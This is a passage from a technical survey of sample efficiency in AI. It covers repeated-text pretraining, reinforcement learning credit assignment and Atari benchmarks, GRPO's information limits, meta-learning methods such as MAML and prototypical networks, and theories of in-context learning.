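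Training time is another obstacle. In *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, Min (2026) found that updating the weights after every 64 passages, instead of 512, increased the useful number of epochs from 8 to 20 for a model with 1.5 billion weights. Cutting the documents into new passages for each epoch, along with changing how the model stores its vocabulary, raised the number to 32. But more frequent updates leave less work for processors to do in parallel, so training takes longer. Min extrapolated that a model with 70 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens of unique text could take over 20 years to get close to its best result.

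### Two bets on much less data

The essayist Gwern thinks a much larger gain is possible. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, he proposes training extremely large models on small, varied and heavily filtered datasets, with a very high learning rate so that each update changes the weights a lot. He expects such a model to memorize little and do poorly until near the end of training, then reach a solution that works far beyond its training examples, as he suspects brains do. He suggests testing this with models of several trillion weights, on tasks such as arithmetic and recognizing small images.

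Gwern himself rates the idea "unlikely". Kim and colleagues' results support one part of it, since strongly regularized models kept improving as they grew far past the usual size for their data. However, the models' loss fell smoothly and leveled off, with no sign of a sudden jump.

Vakde has instead worked with small models on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of colored grids, works out the rule that turns one into the other, and applies it to a new grid. *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* reports training a small transformer from scratch, with no pretraining on text, in an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card. The model solved 44% of the public evaluation puzzles but only 7% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. According to an earlier version of the post, *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in just 70 cents*, more varied data and a deeper network contributed most to the score.

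A model can therefore learn something about abstract puzzles without trillions of tokens, but much of the score comes from training on each new puzzle's examples during the test. In *arc tiny transformer models*, a similar project, a model with 50 million weights solved 9% of the puzzles without this extra training, and nearly 48% with it and 128 attempts on altered versions of each puzzle. ARC Prize, which runs the contest, describes other very small networks that do all their task-specific training during the test. A reader commenting on *dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* says that even ARC depends on prior knowledge that people have and an untrained network lacks.

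The same project offers a small test of whether larger models need less data. A model with 440 million weights solved 9.25% of the puzzles after training on 800 million tokens, about as many as the smaller model solved after 3 billion. The larger model needed just over a quarter of the data but more than twice the computing. This comparison rests on one pair of runs, whose scores differ by a single puzzle.

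### What pretraining saves on a later task

A pretrained model has a head start on a new task. In 2021, Hernandez and colleagues proposed measuring it in units of data, as "effective data transferred". Suppose a pretrained model reaches a certain loss on Python code after fine-tuning on $D_F$ tokens of Python. An untrained model of the same size would need more, say $D_E$, to reach that loss. The data transferred is the difference:

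$$D_T = D_E - D_F$$

If the pretrained model needs 10 million tokens and the untrained one 200 million, pretraining was worth 190 million tokens of Python. Chai and Xiong use the same conversion to value repeated text. $D_T$ doesn't count the resources used in pretraining, so a large value means the model learns the new task from little data, not that it has learned efficiently overall.

Even after pretraining, the training method affects how much a model learns from a given amount of data. Kim and colleagues continued training Llama 3.2 3B, Meta's open pretrained model, on mathematical text. The original model averaged 24% on three mathematics tests. Training on 4 billion tokens with default settings raised its score to 31%. Smaller batches and repeated passes over the same text raised it to 36%, and an ensemble of eight such models reached 41%. A single model trained on the full 73 billion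 tokens with default settings scored 39%.

Kim and colleagues count this as a 17.5-fold saving in data. That figure probably overstates the saving, because the 73-billion-token model didn't use the better settings and might have improved with them. The experiment also had no untrained model for comparison, so it measures how much data a better recipe saves, not how much pretraining saves.

Charlie O'Neill, head of model training at the AI company Baseten, makes a related objection to Patel in *I agree with Dwarkesh that the million-fold sample efficiency gap is real*. He accepts that pretraining is extremely wasteful but thinks that the gap measures "the wrong loop". He considers what the finished model can do more important, since a developer pretrains it once and every later task can benefit.

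### Better learning or better data

Patel doubts that models have become much more sample-efficient in training over the last few years. He thinks they improved mainly because companies gave them more and better data, including the successful attempts that models generate during reinforcement learning. As evidence, he cites a finding by the research group Epoch AI that open models trail the best closed ones by only four months. A competitor can train on answers collected through a leading model's public interface, a form of distillation, but can't copy its training settings or architectural details that way. He argues that catching up would be harder if most of the progress came from those settings and details.

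DeepSeek's focus on data in the later training stages fits this view. But Patel's inference from distillation is weak. Kim and colleagues trained a 300-million-weight model on text generated by an ensemble, and it gained most of an improvement that came from a better learning method, with no human text involved beyond the original 200 million tokens. A competitor who copies a model's answers may likewise be copying the benefits of a better algorithm. Open models could also catch up quickly because researchers publish their methods or change employers.

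The experiments with a fixed amount of text are better evidence that learning itself has improved, because more data can't explain their results. But most of the gains are less than tenfold, and they come from models far smaller than commercial ones. Comparisons between commercial models can't show whether learning has improved either, since a new release usually changes both the data and the training method.

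If models had only absorbed more examples, they should improve little on tasks unlike those examples. Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, says in Patel's *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that reinforcement learning already produces some improvement on such tasks. He also says progress could stall, with models becoming extremely good at everything developers put into a benchmark or training environment but still falling short in real work.

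## Why reinforcement learning needs so much experience

In reinforcement learning, unlike in pretraining, nobody supplies the right answer. The system tries something, receives a reward, and has to work out from that one number which of its actions were worth repeating. The basic method is the policy gradient, which changes the network's weights $\theta$ after each attempt:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,(R - b)\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

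Here $s_t$ is what the system observes at step $t$, $a_t$ is the action it takes, and $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability the network gave to that action. $R$ is the total reward for the attempt, and $b$ is a baseline, usually the average reward of similar attempts. The update makes every action in the attempt more likely if $R$ is above $b$, and less likely if $R$ is below it.

### Rare rewards, shared credit and noise

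The update changes the weights only when some attempts score higher than others. If every attempt scores zero, the baseline is also zero and the weights don't change. A system that must choose correctly between two buttons 20 times in a row will succeed by chance about once in a million attempts. In the Atari game Freeway, for example, the player scores a point only by getting all the way across a busy road. According to *DyMoDreamer* (2025), a new agent that presses buttons at random will almost surely never score within its training budget. Four of the six agents compared in the paper finished with zero points, while the average human score is 30.

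When a reward arrives, the update credits every action equally. If a Go player blunders on move 40 and still wins on move 280, the policy gradient will make the blunder more likely. Eric Jang, a robotics researcher who rebuilt DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, explains on Patel's podcast that AlphaGo avoided this problem with search. It looked ahead from each position and found a better move than its network had proposed, so the network could learn something from every move. Jang thinks this is hard to copy in language models because they almost never write the same continuation twice, while a Go program can try the same few promising moves repeatedly. A Go program can also estimate who is ahead in mid-game, but language models have no comparable way to score half-finished reasoning.

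Undeserved rewards and penalties cancel out only over many attempts. Suppose one choice raises the chance of winning from 50% to 51%. A player would need about 40,000 games, half with each choice, for that difference to reach two standard errors. Halving the standard error takes four times as many games.

Search doesn't remove the need for experience either. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, played 21 million games in training. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021) calculate in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* that a professional playing five games a day would need 11,500 years to play that many.

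### Atari games in hours of play

Atari games give the clearest record of how much sample efficiency has improved, because researchers have used the same games for over a decade and frames convert directly into playing time, at 60 frames a second. Researchers usually report scores on a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is a human tester's average score.

| Agent | Main change | Frames | Hours of play | Level reached |
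|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN (2015) | Deep network and replay memory | 200 million | 926 | 96% median on 26 games |
| Rainbow (2017) | Six additions to DQN | 7 million | 32 | DQN's best median on 57 games |
| EfficientZero (2021) | Learned model of the game, with search | 400,000 | 1.9 | 109% median on 26 games |
| BBF (2023) | Larger network, with many more updates | 400,000 | 1.9 | Over 100% on 26 games, averaging the middle half of runs |

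DQN learns to predict how much future reward each button press will bring. After each press, training moves the prediction toward the reward just received plus the highest prediction for the next screen, so credit for a point gradually passes back to the actions that led to it. DQN also stores its last million experiences and trains on random samples from them, so it can learn from the same moment more than once. *Rainbow* (Hessel, Modayil and colleagues, 2017) combined DQN with six later improvements. Two of these are replaying surprising moments more often and counting several steps of reward at once so that credit travels back faster.

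The two-hour test, called Atari 100k, allows 100,000 actions in each of 26 games. Each action lasts four frames, so the limit is 400,000 frames, or 111 minutes, per game, about as long as the human tester practiced. EfficientZero, by Ye and colleagues, was the first agent to beat the human median under this limit. It learns a model of the game and uses it to try out sequences of moves before making one. Earlier agents of this kind trained their models only to predict rewards and good moves, which gave them very little to learn from. EfficientZero also compares its prediction of the next screen with the actual one, so it has hundreds of numbers to learn from at each step, even when no points are scored.

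BBF, introduced in *Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2023), reaches a similar level without looking ahead. It updates its network eight times per action, whereas DQN updates once every four actions. So much training on so little data causes overfitting, as repeated text does in pretraining. To counter this, BBF uses weight decay and periodically moves the network's weights partway back to random values. Without such measures, enlarging an earlier agent's network made its scores collapse.

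Progress since then has been slower. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) named a revised EfficientZero as the record holder. Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, replaced BBF's network with five networks whose predictions the agent averages. On a scale where 1 is human level, this raised the score from 0.84 to 0.96, while a single network about as large as the five combined scored 0.72. Ensembles also helped language models trained on little text. The five networks took about eight times as much computing as one. To save money, the comparison used two updates per action, so none of these scores is a record.

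The 26 games behind the "human level" result exclude those that need advanced exploration or memory, and BBF still fell short of the human score in some of them. The human tester was also far from the best player. Measured against world records, Rainbow's median score after 200 million frames was about 4%, according to *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019).

### What people bring to a new game

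EfficientZero and BBF start from random weights, so by one measure they learn these games from as little play as a person. But the test records only the human tester's score after two hours of practice, and a person may be competent within minutes. Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games* cites an agent that needed about four million key presses, or 37 hours of play, to finish a game, even though its designers gave it a form of curiosity to help it explore. The article adds that people usually work out entirely new game mechanics in under 10 hours, but it doesn't make clear whether the two figures refer to similar games.

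Much of the human advantage comes from knowledge that people already have. Players in the experiment with disguised objects (Dubey et al., 2018) were so slow because they could no longer assume that a ladder is for climbing or that spikes are dangerous. An agent that starts with random weights lacks this knowledge in every game and has to learn it from the score alone. A fair comparison would need either a person without that knowledge or an agent that has it.

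### How little a pass or fail reveals

A pretrained language model does start with a great deal of knowledge. It can attempt a mathematics problem and sometimes succeed, which greatly reduces the exploration problem. Developers often train such models with Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which DeepSeek researchers introduced in 2024. The model makes $G$ attempts at the same problem, and a program gives each one a reward $r_i$. In the simplified form that Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) use in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, the group's average serves as the baseline:

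$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j$$

$A_i$ replaces $R - b$ in the policy gradient. If two of eight attempts pass, the average reward is 0.25. Every token in the two successful attempts gets $+0.75$, and every token in the six failures gets $-0.25$, including tokens in correct steps that came before the mistake. If all eight fail, every token gets zero and the model learns nothing from the group. With a pass rate of 1%, this happens to 92% of groups.

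The information in these rewards is easy to calculate. A pass-or-fail result with pass rate $p$ carries, on average,

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. This comes to 1 bit at a pass rate of 50%, 0.81 at 25% and 0.08 at 1%. If each of the eight attempts is 10,000 tokens long, the group supplies at most 6.5 bits for 80,000 generated tokens. Toby Ord, in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), estimates that pretraining supplies about 3 bits per token for most of its length, or 240,000 bits for the same number of tokens. That is 37,000 times as much. For tasks that take a million tokens per attempt, the gap is in the millions.

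Ord cautions that these are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that some bits are more useful than others. Whether a program worked is always relevant to programming, while the exact wording of a hasty online comment is nearly worthless. Beren Millidge develops this idea in *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026). He points out that reinforcement learning can take a model from barely managing a task to near-perfect results in a few hundred to a few thousand updates, and sometimes produces strong gains in ten. His explanation, which he labels speculative, is that every bit of reward is about the task, while nearly every bit from pretraining is about something else. He also notes that training a model to imitate its own successful attempts works less well than the policy gradient, even though imitation provides a signal on every token.

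Ten updates can still require a lot of experience. If each update uses 500 attempts of 10,000 tokens, the total is 50 million tokens. Millidge also accepts that rewards provide few bits of information. He argues that reinforcement learning works on language models because they are already close to having the skill, and that it could not teach a language from scratch. This is why developers first add midtraining on similar tasks, and why Atari agents, which had to learn to see from the same limited reward signal, needed so much more play.

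### Learning from error messages

A failed program usually produces more than a fail. It may produce an error message with a line number and the input that caused the crash, all of which GRPO ignores. Hübotter and colleagues use this text to work out which tokens were at fault. The model first writes an answer $y$ to a question $x$. The training program then puts the feedback $f$ into the context window and has the same model recalculate the probability of each token it wrote. The credit for token $t$ is

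$$A_t = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, f, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the answer up to that point. A token that looks worse in light of the feedback gets a negative value. In one example, the model wrote a function that returns the numbers from 1 to $n$, and the feedback was not to include $n$. The probabilities fell mainly at the part of the code that set the end of the range. The update then moves the model's original predictions toward the ones it made with the feedback in view, so that it can do better without feedback next time.

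On 131 recent programming-contest problems, a model with 8 billion weights scored 48.8% this way, compared with 41.2% for an improved GRPO, and it matched GRPO's final score with a quarter as many attempts. The model trained on the same problems it was scored on, with half of each problem's tests held back, so the result is a better measure of how fast it learned those problems than of how well it would do on others. Part of the gain came from the feedback itself. When Hübotter and colleagues averaged the credit over the whole answer, as in GRPO, the method still beat GRPO, but by less.

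The method depends on the model's ability to understand its mistakes. The gain was small for the smallest models in the same family, and with an older model of 1.5 billion weights the method did worse than GRPO. However, the method can learn before the first success. On problems that the original model had less than a 3% chance of solving in 64 attempts, it needed a third as many attempts as repeated sampling to find solutions. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) uses a similar idea, training the model's first attempt toward the answer it gives after a critique.

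### Domains that nobody can replay

Patel argues that developers have put up with this inefficiency by choosing domains where models can easily make many attempts. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, he writes that a domain must be "grindable" as well as checkable. In programming, a developer can give a thousand agents identical copies of a project and have them all attempt the same feature. In computer use, where a model operates ordinary websites and applications, it is easy to check whether an agent ordered the right item, but Amazon would detect and block a thousand agents going through the same checkout. Patel thinks this helps explain why computer use has improved more slowly than programming and mathematics.

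The argument fits the way GRPO works. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, which makes sense because all the attempts began with the same problem. If each agent faced a different website, a high reward might only mean that the site was easy.

Computer use is weak evidence for it, though. Patel mentions that models see much less high-quality visual data in pretraining and that video fills the context window quickly. He also expects rapid progress once models can build accurate copies of websites to practice on. His argument would therefore fit either slow progress or better scores, especially better scores on tests such as OSWorld, which runs each task in a virtual machine that researchers can reset. A model that learned to use live websites from a few attempts at each, without having practiced on copies, would be stronger evidence against him.

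Patel's argument matters more for work such as building a company, winning a court case or running an election campaign, where the result may take years to arrive and no one can rerun the work with one decision changed. An agent might practice in a learned model of the world, as EfficientZero does. But EfficientZero could learn its model from two hours of play in a game with fixed rules, and errors in a learned model limit the value of practicing in it.

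AI companies are betting that skills learned in replayable domains will carry over to other domains. Patel doubts it, partly because Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told him that models can get worse when they handle longer contexts than they were trained on. Patel admits he may be reading too much into the remark, which was about context length, not new kinds of work. Ord also expects reinforcement learning to produce deep but narrow skills, and points out that training DeepMind's Atari agents on one game usually made it harder for them to learn another. But those agents had no pretraining, so they had little general knowledge to carry from one game to the next.

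## Learning to learn: from few-shot methods to in-context learning

An Atari agent that starts with random weights has to learn to interpret the screen from scratch in each game. Meta-learning, or learning to learn, trains a system on many tasks so that it needs little data for the next one. The usual test is few-shot classification, which Vinyals, Blundell and colleagues (2016) helped to standardize in *Matching Networks for One Shot Learning*. In an N-way, K-shot test, the system gets K labelled examples of each of N classes it did not see in training, then sorts new examples into those classes. In a 5-way, 1-shot image test, it gets one labelled picture from each of five classes, and random guessing is 20% accurate.

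Most of the early results come from two image datasets. Omniglot contains 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, each drawn by 20 people. miniImageNet has 60,000 color photographs in 100 classes.

Vinyals and colleagues reasoned that training should resemble the test, so they divided training into episodes. In each episode, a program picks a few classes at random, gives the network a few labelled examples, and scores it on other images from the same classes. Because the classes change every time, the network can't rely on memorizing them and has to learn a general way of using examples. This takes a lot of data. To prepare a network to learn a few new Omniglot characters from one drawing each, they trained it on 1,200 other characters and rotated copies of them, which made 4,800 classes.

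### Comparison with stored examples

A matching network turns each image into a list of numbers and labels a new image $\hat{x}$ by comparing it with the labelled ones:

$$\hat{y} = \sum_i a(\hat{x}, x_i)\, y_i$$

Here $x_i$ is a labelled image and $y_i$ is its label. The weights $a$ add up to one and are larger for images more similar to the new one. This is the attention mechanism that language models use, with the new image as the query, the labelled images as keys and their labels as values.

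Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017) simplified the method in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*. They average the lists for each class into a prototype $c_k$, and the probability of class $k$ falls with the squared distance to it:

$$p(k \mid \hat{x}) = \frac{e^{-\lVert f(\hat{x}) - c_k\rVert^2}}{\sum_j e^{-\lVert f(\hat{x}) - c_j\rVert^2}}$$

Suppose the network $f$ reduces each drawing to two numbers. Two drawings of one letter give (0, 1) and (2, 1), so its prototype is their average, (1, 1). Two drawings of another letter give (3, 2) and (3, 4), so its prototype is (3, 3). A new drawing at (1, 2) has squared distances of 1 and 5 from the two prototypes, so the first letter gets a probability of $1/(1+e^{-4})$, or 98%. Learning a new letter only requires storing another average, with no change to the weights. Prototypical networks reached 98.8% accuracy on 5-way, 1-shot Omniglot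 but 49.4% on 5-way, 1-shot miniImageNet.

### A starting point for fast training

Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017) proposed a method that does change the weights for each new task. *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, or MAML, searches for starting weights from which one or a few gradient steps are enough. An inner update adapts the starting weights $\theta$ to task $i$, and an outer update improves the starting weights themselves:

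$$\theta'_i = \theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_i(\theta) \qquad\qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \beta \nabla_\theta \sum_i \mathcal{L}_i(\theta'_i)$$

The two updates use different examples from the same task, so the outer update is based on how well the model does on new examples after adapting.

For example, a model might predict $y = \theta x$ with a single weight that starts at $\theta = 1$, on a task whose true rule is $y = 3x$. On the example $x = 1$, $y = 3$, the squared error has a gradient of −4, so an inner step of size 0.25 moves the weight to 2. On a second example, $x = 2$, $y = 6$, the adapted model predicts 4, and the gradient with respect to the adapted weight is −8. Each unit added to the starting weight adds only half a unit to the adapted weight, so the outer gradient, taken with respect to the starting weight, is −4. Other tasks give outer gradients of other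 sizes and signs, and the outer update adds them up.

Computing that factor of one half requires second derivatives, which are slow to calculate in a large network. Finn and colleagues left them out and still got 48.1% accuracy on 5-way, 1-shot miniImageNet, compared with 48.7% for the full method.

The MAML paper also tests the method on sine waves of varying height and phase. After training on many waves, a network could fit a new one from five points. Even when all five points lay in one half of the range, it could predict the other half, so it had learned what sine waves have in common. A network with ordinary pretraining on the same waves failed because different waves had contradictory outputs for the same input.

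### Learning in a network's internal state

*RL²*, by Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), keeps the weights fixed during a new task and lets a recurrent network adapt through its hidden state, a list of numbers that it updates at every step and carries forward. The network also receives its last action and reward as input. Suppose it faces two slot machines with unknown odds. It tries the left-hand machine and loses, then tries the right-hand one and wins. Both results are now in its hidden state, so it can favor the right-hand machine on the third pull. The state resets when a new pair of machines arrives.

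Ordinary reinforcement learning slowly adjusts the network's weights over many sets of slot machines to maximize the total reward from each set. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, explains that the network also learns to explore as a result, because finding the better machine early increases the total.

With 10 slot machines and 100 pulls, the trained network won 83.5 times on average. Random play won 49.9 times, and the Gittins index, a method designed for such problems, won 82.8 times. With 50 machines and 500 pulls, the network won 439 times and the Gittins index won 464. Duan and colleagues then trained the same network to imitate the Gittins index, and the gap disappeared. The hidden state could therefore support the better strategy, but the slow outer training hadn't produced it.

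Memory-augmented neural networks used a similar approach for images and reached 82.8% on 5-way, 1-shot Omniglot. MAML reached 89.7% with a comparably simple network.

### Omniglot and Bayesian program learning

Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, who created Omniglot, took a different approach to learning from one example in *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction* (2015). They represent a character as a small program for drawing it, which specifies the pen strokes, the shorter movements within them, and how the strokes connect. Given one image, their system searches for the programs most likely to have produced it, then adjusts each program to fit a second image. If one program fits both images well, they probably show the same character. The system used finished images and pen recordings from 30 alphabets to learn which movements are common and how much people's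 drawings vary.

In a 20-way, 1-shot test with characters from a single alphabet, this system had an error rate of 3.3%, compared with 4.5% for people and 13.5% for an ordinary image network. The system's error rate rose to 14.0% when it had to draw each character in a single stroke, so building characters from parts accounted for much of its advantage.

*The Omniglot challenge* (Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, 2019) reports that most meta-learning papers had used an easier test, with characters from different alphabets and more training classes. Prototypical networks had an error rate of 4.0% on the easier test but 13.7% on the original, no better than the ordinary network from 2015. With only five alphabets to learn from, which is closer to a person's experience, their error rate was about 30%, while that of Bayesian program learning was still only about 4%.

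Part of that efficiency comes from knowledge of how people write, which its designers built in. Under Chollet's definition of intelligence, that knowledge counts as priors, and it does not help in recognizing objects such as dogs.

### Simple baselines and reused features

Two studies from 2019 raised doubts about how much the special training methods had contributed. One of them, *A Closer Look at Few-shot Classification* (Chen et al., 2019), compared these methods with a plain baseline under the same conditions. The baseline trains an ordinary classifier, freezes everything except the final layer, and trains a new final layer on the few examples. Earlier researchers had underestimated the baseline because they trained it without altered copies of the images, such as crops and mirror images. Adding these copies raised its 5-shot accuracy on miniImageNet from 54.5% to 62.5%. A variant called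 Baseline++ replaces the ordinary final layer with one that compares the direction of an image's feature vector with that of a learned vector for each class.

| Method | miniImageNet, 1 example | miniImageNet, 5 examples | Bird species, 5 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 42.1% | 62.5% | 65.6% |
| Baseline++ | 48.2% | 66.4% | 62.0% |
| Matching networks | 48.1% | 63.5% | 53.1% |
| Prototypical networks | 44.4% | 64.2% | 62.0% |
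| MAML | 46.5% | 62.7% | 51.3% |

All tests are 5-way. The last column shows how well systems trained on miniImageNet told bird species apart. That test used a deeper network, so its scores aren't comparable with those in the other two columns.

The plain baseline did worse than the meta-learning methods with one example per class, roughly as well with five, and better on birds. Chen and colleagues think the meta-learning methods did badly on birds because they had been trained only on classes from one dataset. Taking more gradient steps on the new examples improved MAML considerably, so it had been adapting too little.

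*Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?* (Raghu et al., 2019) examined what MAML's inner update changes. The final layer has to change, because the same output might stand for "dog" in one task and "airplane" in the next. Freezing all the other layers during adaptation lowered 1-shot accuracy on miniImageNet only from 46.9% to 46.3%, and 5-shot accuracy from 63.1% to 61.0%. MAML had mostly learned features that work for many tasks, and it hardly changed them for a new one.

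Reusing features may work less well when the new task is very different from the training tasks. *Meta-ticket* (2022) cites evidence that BOIL, which adapts the earlier layers and freezes the final one, does better than MAML when the test images come from another dataset.

### GPT-3 and few-shot learning without episodes

Pretraining on text supplies general features on a much larger scale, and OpenAI's GPT-3 showed that it can also produce fast adaptation. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) describes pretraining as the outer loop of meta-learning and in-context learning as the inner loop. Nobody designed episodes for this training, but ordinary text contains many small repeated tasks, such as a column of sums or a glossary of French words. A network that uses the first entries to predict the later ones gets a lower loss, so next-token training favors networks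 that can learn from context. As in RL², the network adapts to a new task through its internal activations.

Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 with no examples, with one, and with as many as fit in its context window of 2,048 tokens, usually 10 to 100. Fine-tuning, the standard method at the time, typically needed thousands of labelled examples or more. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3's accuracy rose from 64.3% with no examples to 68.0% with one and 71.2% with many. The benefit of examples tended to grow with model size. Even with examples, GPT-3 did poorly on some tasks, including judging whether one sentence follows from another.

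Brown and colleagues left open whether the examples taught GPT-3 a new task or only showed it which familiar task to perform.

### Copying with induction heads

The best-understood mechanism is a pair of attention heads, the units within a layer that each carry out their own attention step. Suppose a story mentions "Ilse Varga" and later uses "Ilse" again, and that each name is one token. In an earlier layer, one head has added information about the preceding token to each position, so the position of "Varga" also encodes "Ilse". At the second "Ilse", a head in a later layer, called the induction head, attends to "Varga" because its query matches the key there. The induction head then copies that token's value forward, which raises the probability that "Varga" comes next. This works even if the name never appeared in pretraining, so in this simple case the model does acquire something new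 from its context.

In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), Olsson and colleagues made the broader claim that these heads play a major role in in-context learning generally, including in large models. Part of their evidence was that induction heads appear abruptly during training, just as the ability to learn from context improves sharply. This timing alone does not show that the heads cause the improvement.

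Experiments that disable induction heads provide stronger evidence. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on artificial token sequences. With these heads switched off, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights did no better than chance, and a model with 3 billion did much worse but still beat chance. Switching off the same number of other heads made little difference. Artificial sequences may favor copying, but *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) reports that Crosbie and Shutova (2025) also found significant drops in performance on a range of language tasks.

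New examples rarely repeat old ones word for word, so copying after an exact match can't fully explain in-context learning. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) shows that the same circuit can also use partial matches and combine evidence from shorter and longer stretches of context, much as older statistical language models did. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) adds that the mechanism becomes more complex in larger models but still relies on matching and retrieval.

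### Gradient descent inside attention

Attention can also imitate training. Take a linear model $\hat{y} = w \cdot x$ with all its weights at zero, and one gradient step of size $\eta$ on half the squared error over the examples $(x_i, y_i)$. The new weights are $w = \eta \sum_i y_i x_i$, so the prediction for a new input $\hat{x}$ is

$$\hat{y} = \eta \sum_i (x_i \cdot \hat{x})\, y_i$$

This has the same form as the matching network's formula, with each label weighted by a measure of similarity. If the examples are 1 → 3 and 2 → 6 and the step size is 0.2, the prediction for 4 is $0.2\,(4 \times 3 + 8 \times 6) = 12$, which is correct for the rule $y = 3x$. A simplified attention layer can compute this sum, so it can produce the result of a training step on the examples without changing its own weights.

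Von Oswald and colleagues, in *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022), trained attention-only networks on simple regression problems and found strong evidence that the networks had learned to perform gradient descent. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that transformers instead learn a second-order method, which also uses the curvature of the loss and therefore needs fewer steps.

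Both results concern numerical regression, and a language model may process examples in ordinary text differently. Evidence from language is indirect. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* mentions findings that rarer items in the context influence a model more, as they would if it learned from its errors. A Bayesian learner would also change its predictions more after a surprising item, so these findings don't show which method the model uses.

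### Inferring the task

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, propose that the model works out which hidden concept the examples share. Its prediction is an average over possible concepts $c$, weighted by how probable the prompt makes each one:

$$p(\text{output} \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_c p(\text{output} \mid c, \text{prompt})\; p(c \mid \text{prompt})$$

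If the first example is "Singapore → Singapore", the task could be to repeat the word or to name the country. A second example, "Kyoto → Japan", rules out repetition, so the answer for "Lyon" should be "France". On this account, the examples mainly identify a task that the model already knows from pretraining.

On this account, in-context learning also depends on the training data. Xie and colleagues show that it can arise when documents are coherent over long stretches. To predict the end of such a document, a model has to infer from the beginning what kind of document it is. Shuffling the sentences of many documents together would make the beginning much less useful for predicting the end, so training would do less to develop this skill.

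Models trained on a small artificial language to test the theory learned from examples in context. They also reproduced some oddities of large models, such as sensitivity to the order of the examples. LSTMs, an older type of recurrent network, learned in context as well as transformers did. Induction heads are a form of attention, which LSTMs lack, so they can't be the only way for a network to learn from context.

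Language models don't behave exactly like Bayesian learners. If the order of the data doesn't matter, a Bayesian's forecast should stay the same on average as new data arrive. Someone who gives a coin a 60% chance of heads may revise that estimate after each toss, but shouldn't expect the revisions to raise or lower it on average. *AutoElicit* (2024) cites evidence that language models violate this condition.

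More recent work suggests that models combine several mechanisms. *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) studied how Meta's Llama-3.1-8B learns the structure of a graph, or network of linked items, from its context. The most plausible explanation was that the model stores patterns from the context, separately represents the structure behind them, and uses both to predict. Neither copying by induction heads alone nor Bayesian inference alone explained the model's behavior and internal activity.

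## What a model can learn from material in its context window

GPT-3's context window could hold only a few dozen examples of a task, but a window of a million tokens can hold thousands of examples or several books. If a model could learn a job by reading that much at once, developers would have less reason to change its weights.

### Hundreds of examples in one prompt

Agarwal and colleagues (2024) found that many-shot prompting, which puts hundreds or thousands of examples in the prompt, can improve a model's results on difficult tasks. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) cites two other groups with similar findings.

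More examples don't always help, though. In *AdapShot* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B answered 76% of a set of science questions correctly with 256 examples but only 73% with 512, and it ran out of memory at 1,024. *MachineLearningLM* (2025) compares language models with a random forest, a standard statistical method that combines many decision trees and is trained only on the examples. The task below, from the sylvine dataset, is to sort the rows of a data table into classes.

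| Examples | Random forest | Ordinary Qwen model | Model with extra pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 59.9% | 60.7% | 55.7% |
| 64 | 88.2% | 61.0% | 80.8% |
| 512 | 90.7% | 59.9% | 84.0% |

On the sylvine dataset, the ordinary model was no more accurate with 512 examples than with 8. Extra pretraining designed for many-shot learning closed most of the gap with the random forest. On another dataset, splice, the specially trained model reached only 53% with 512 examples, compared with 91% for the random forest. A model would not have learned the rule behind sylvine from ordinary text, so these results fit the account by Xie and colleagues, in which examples mainly help a model identify a task it already knows.

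### Reading facts and training on them

Lampinen and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared fine-tuning Gemini 1.5 Flash on a set of documents with putting the same documents in the unchanged model's context window. They then asked questions whose answers followed from the documents but did not appear there in the same form. The facts were fictional or used nonsense words, so the model could not have learned them in pretraining.

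One set of documents, created by Berglund and colleagues for an earlier study, described fictional celebrities, such as a film director named Daphne Barrington. For the celebrities in the test, the name always came before the description in training. The model had to match each description to one of four names. It was almost always right with the documents in context but almost always wrong after fine-tuning, although guessing would have been right 25% of the time. The test was unusually hard on fine-tuning because the options included other celebrities whose names had followed descriptions in training, and the fine-tuned model picked those names regardless of the question.

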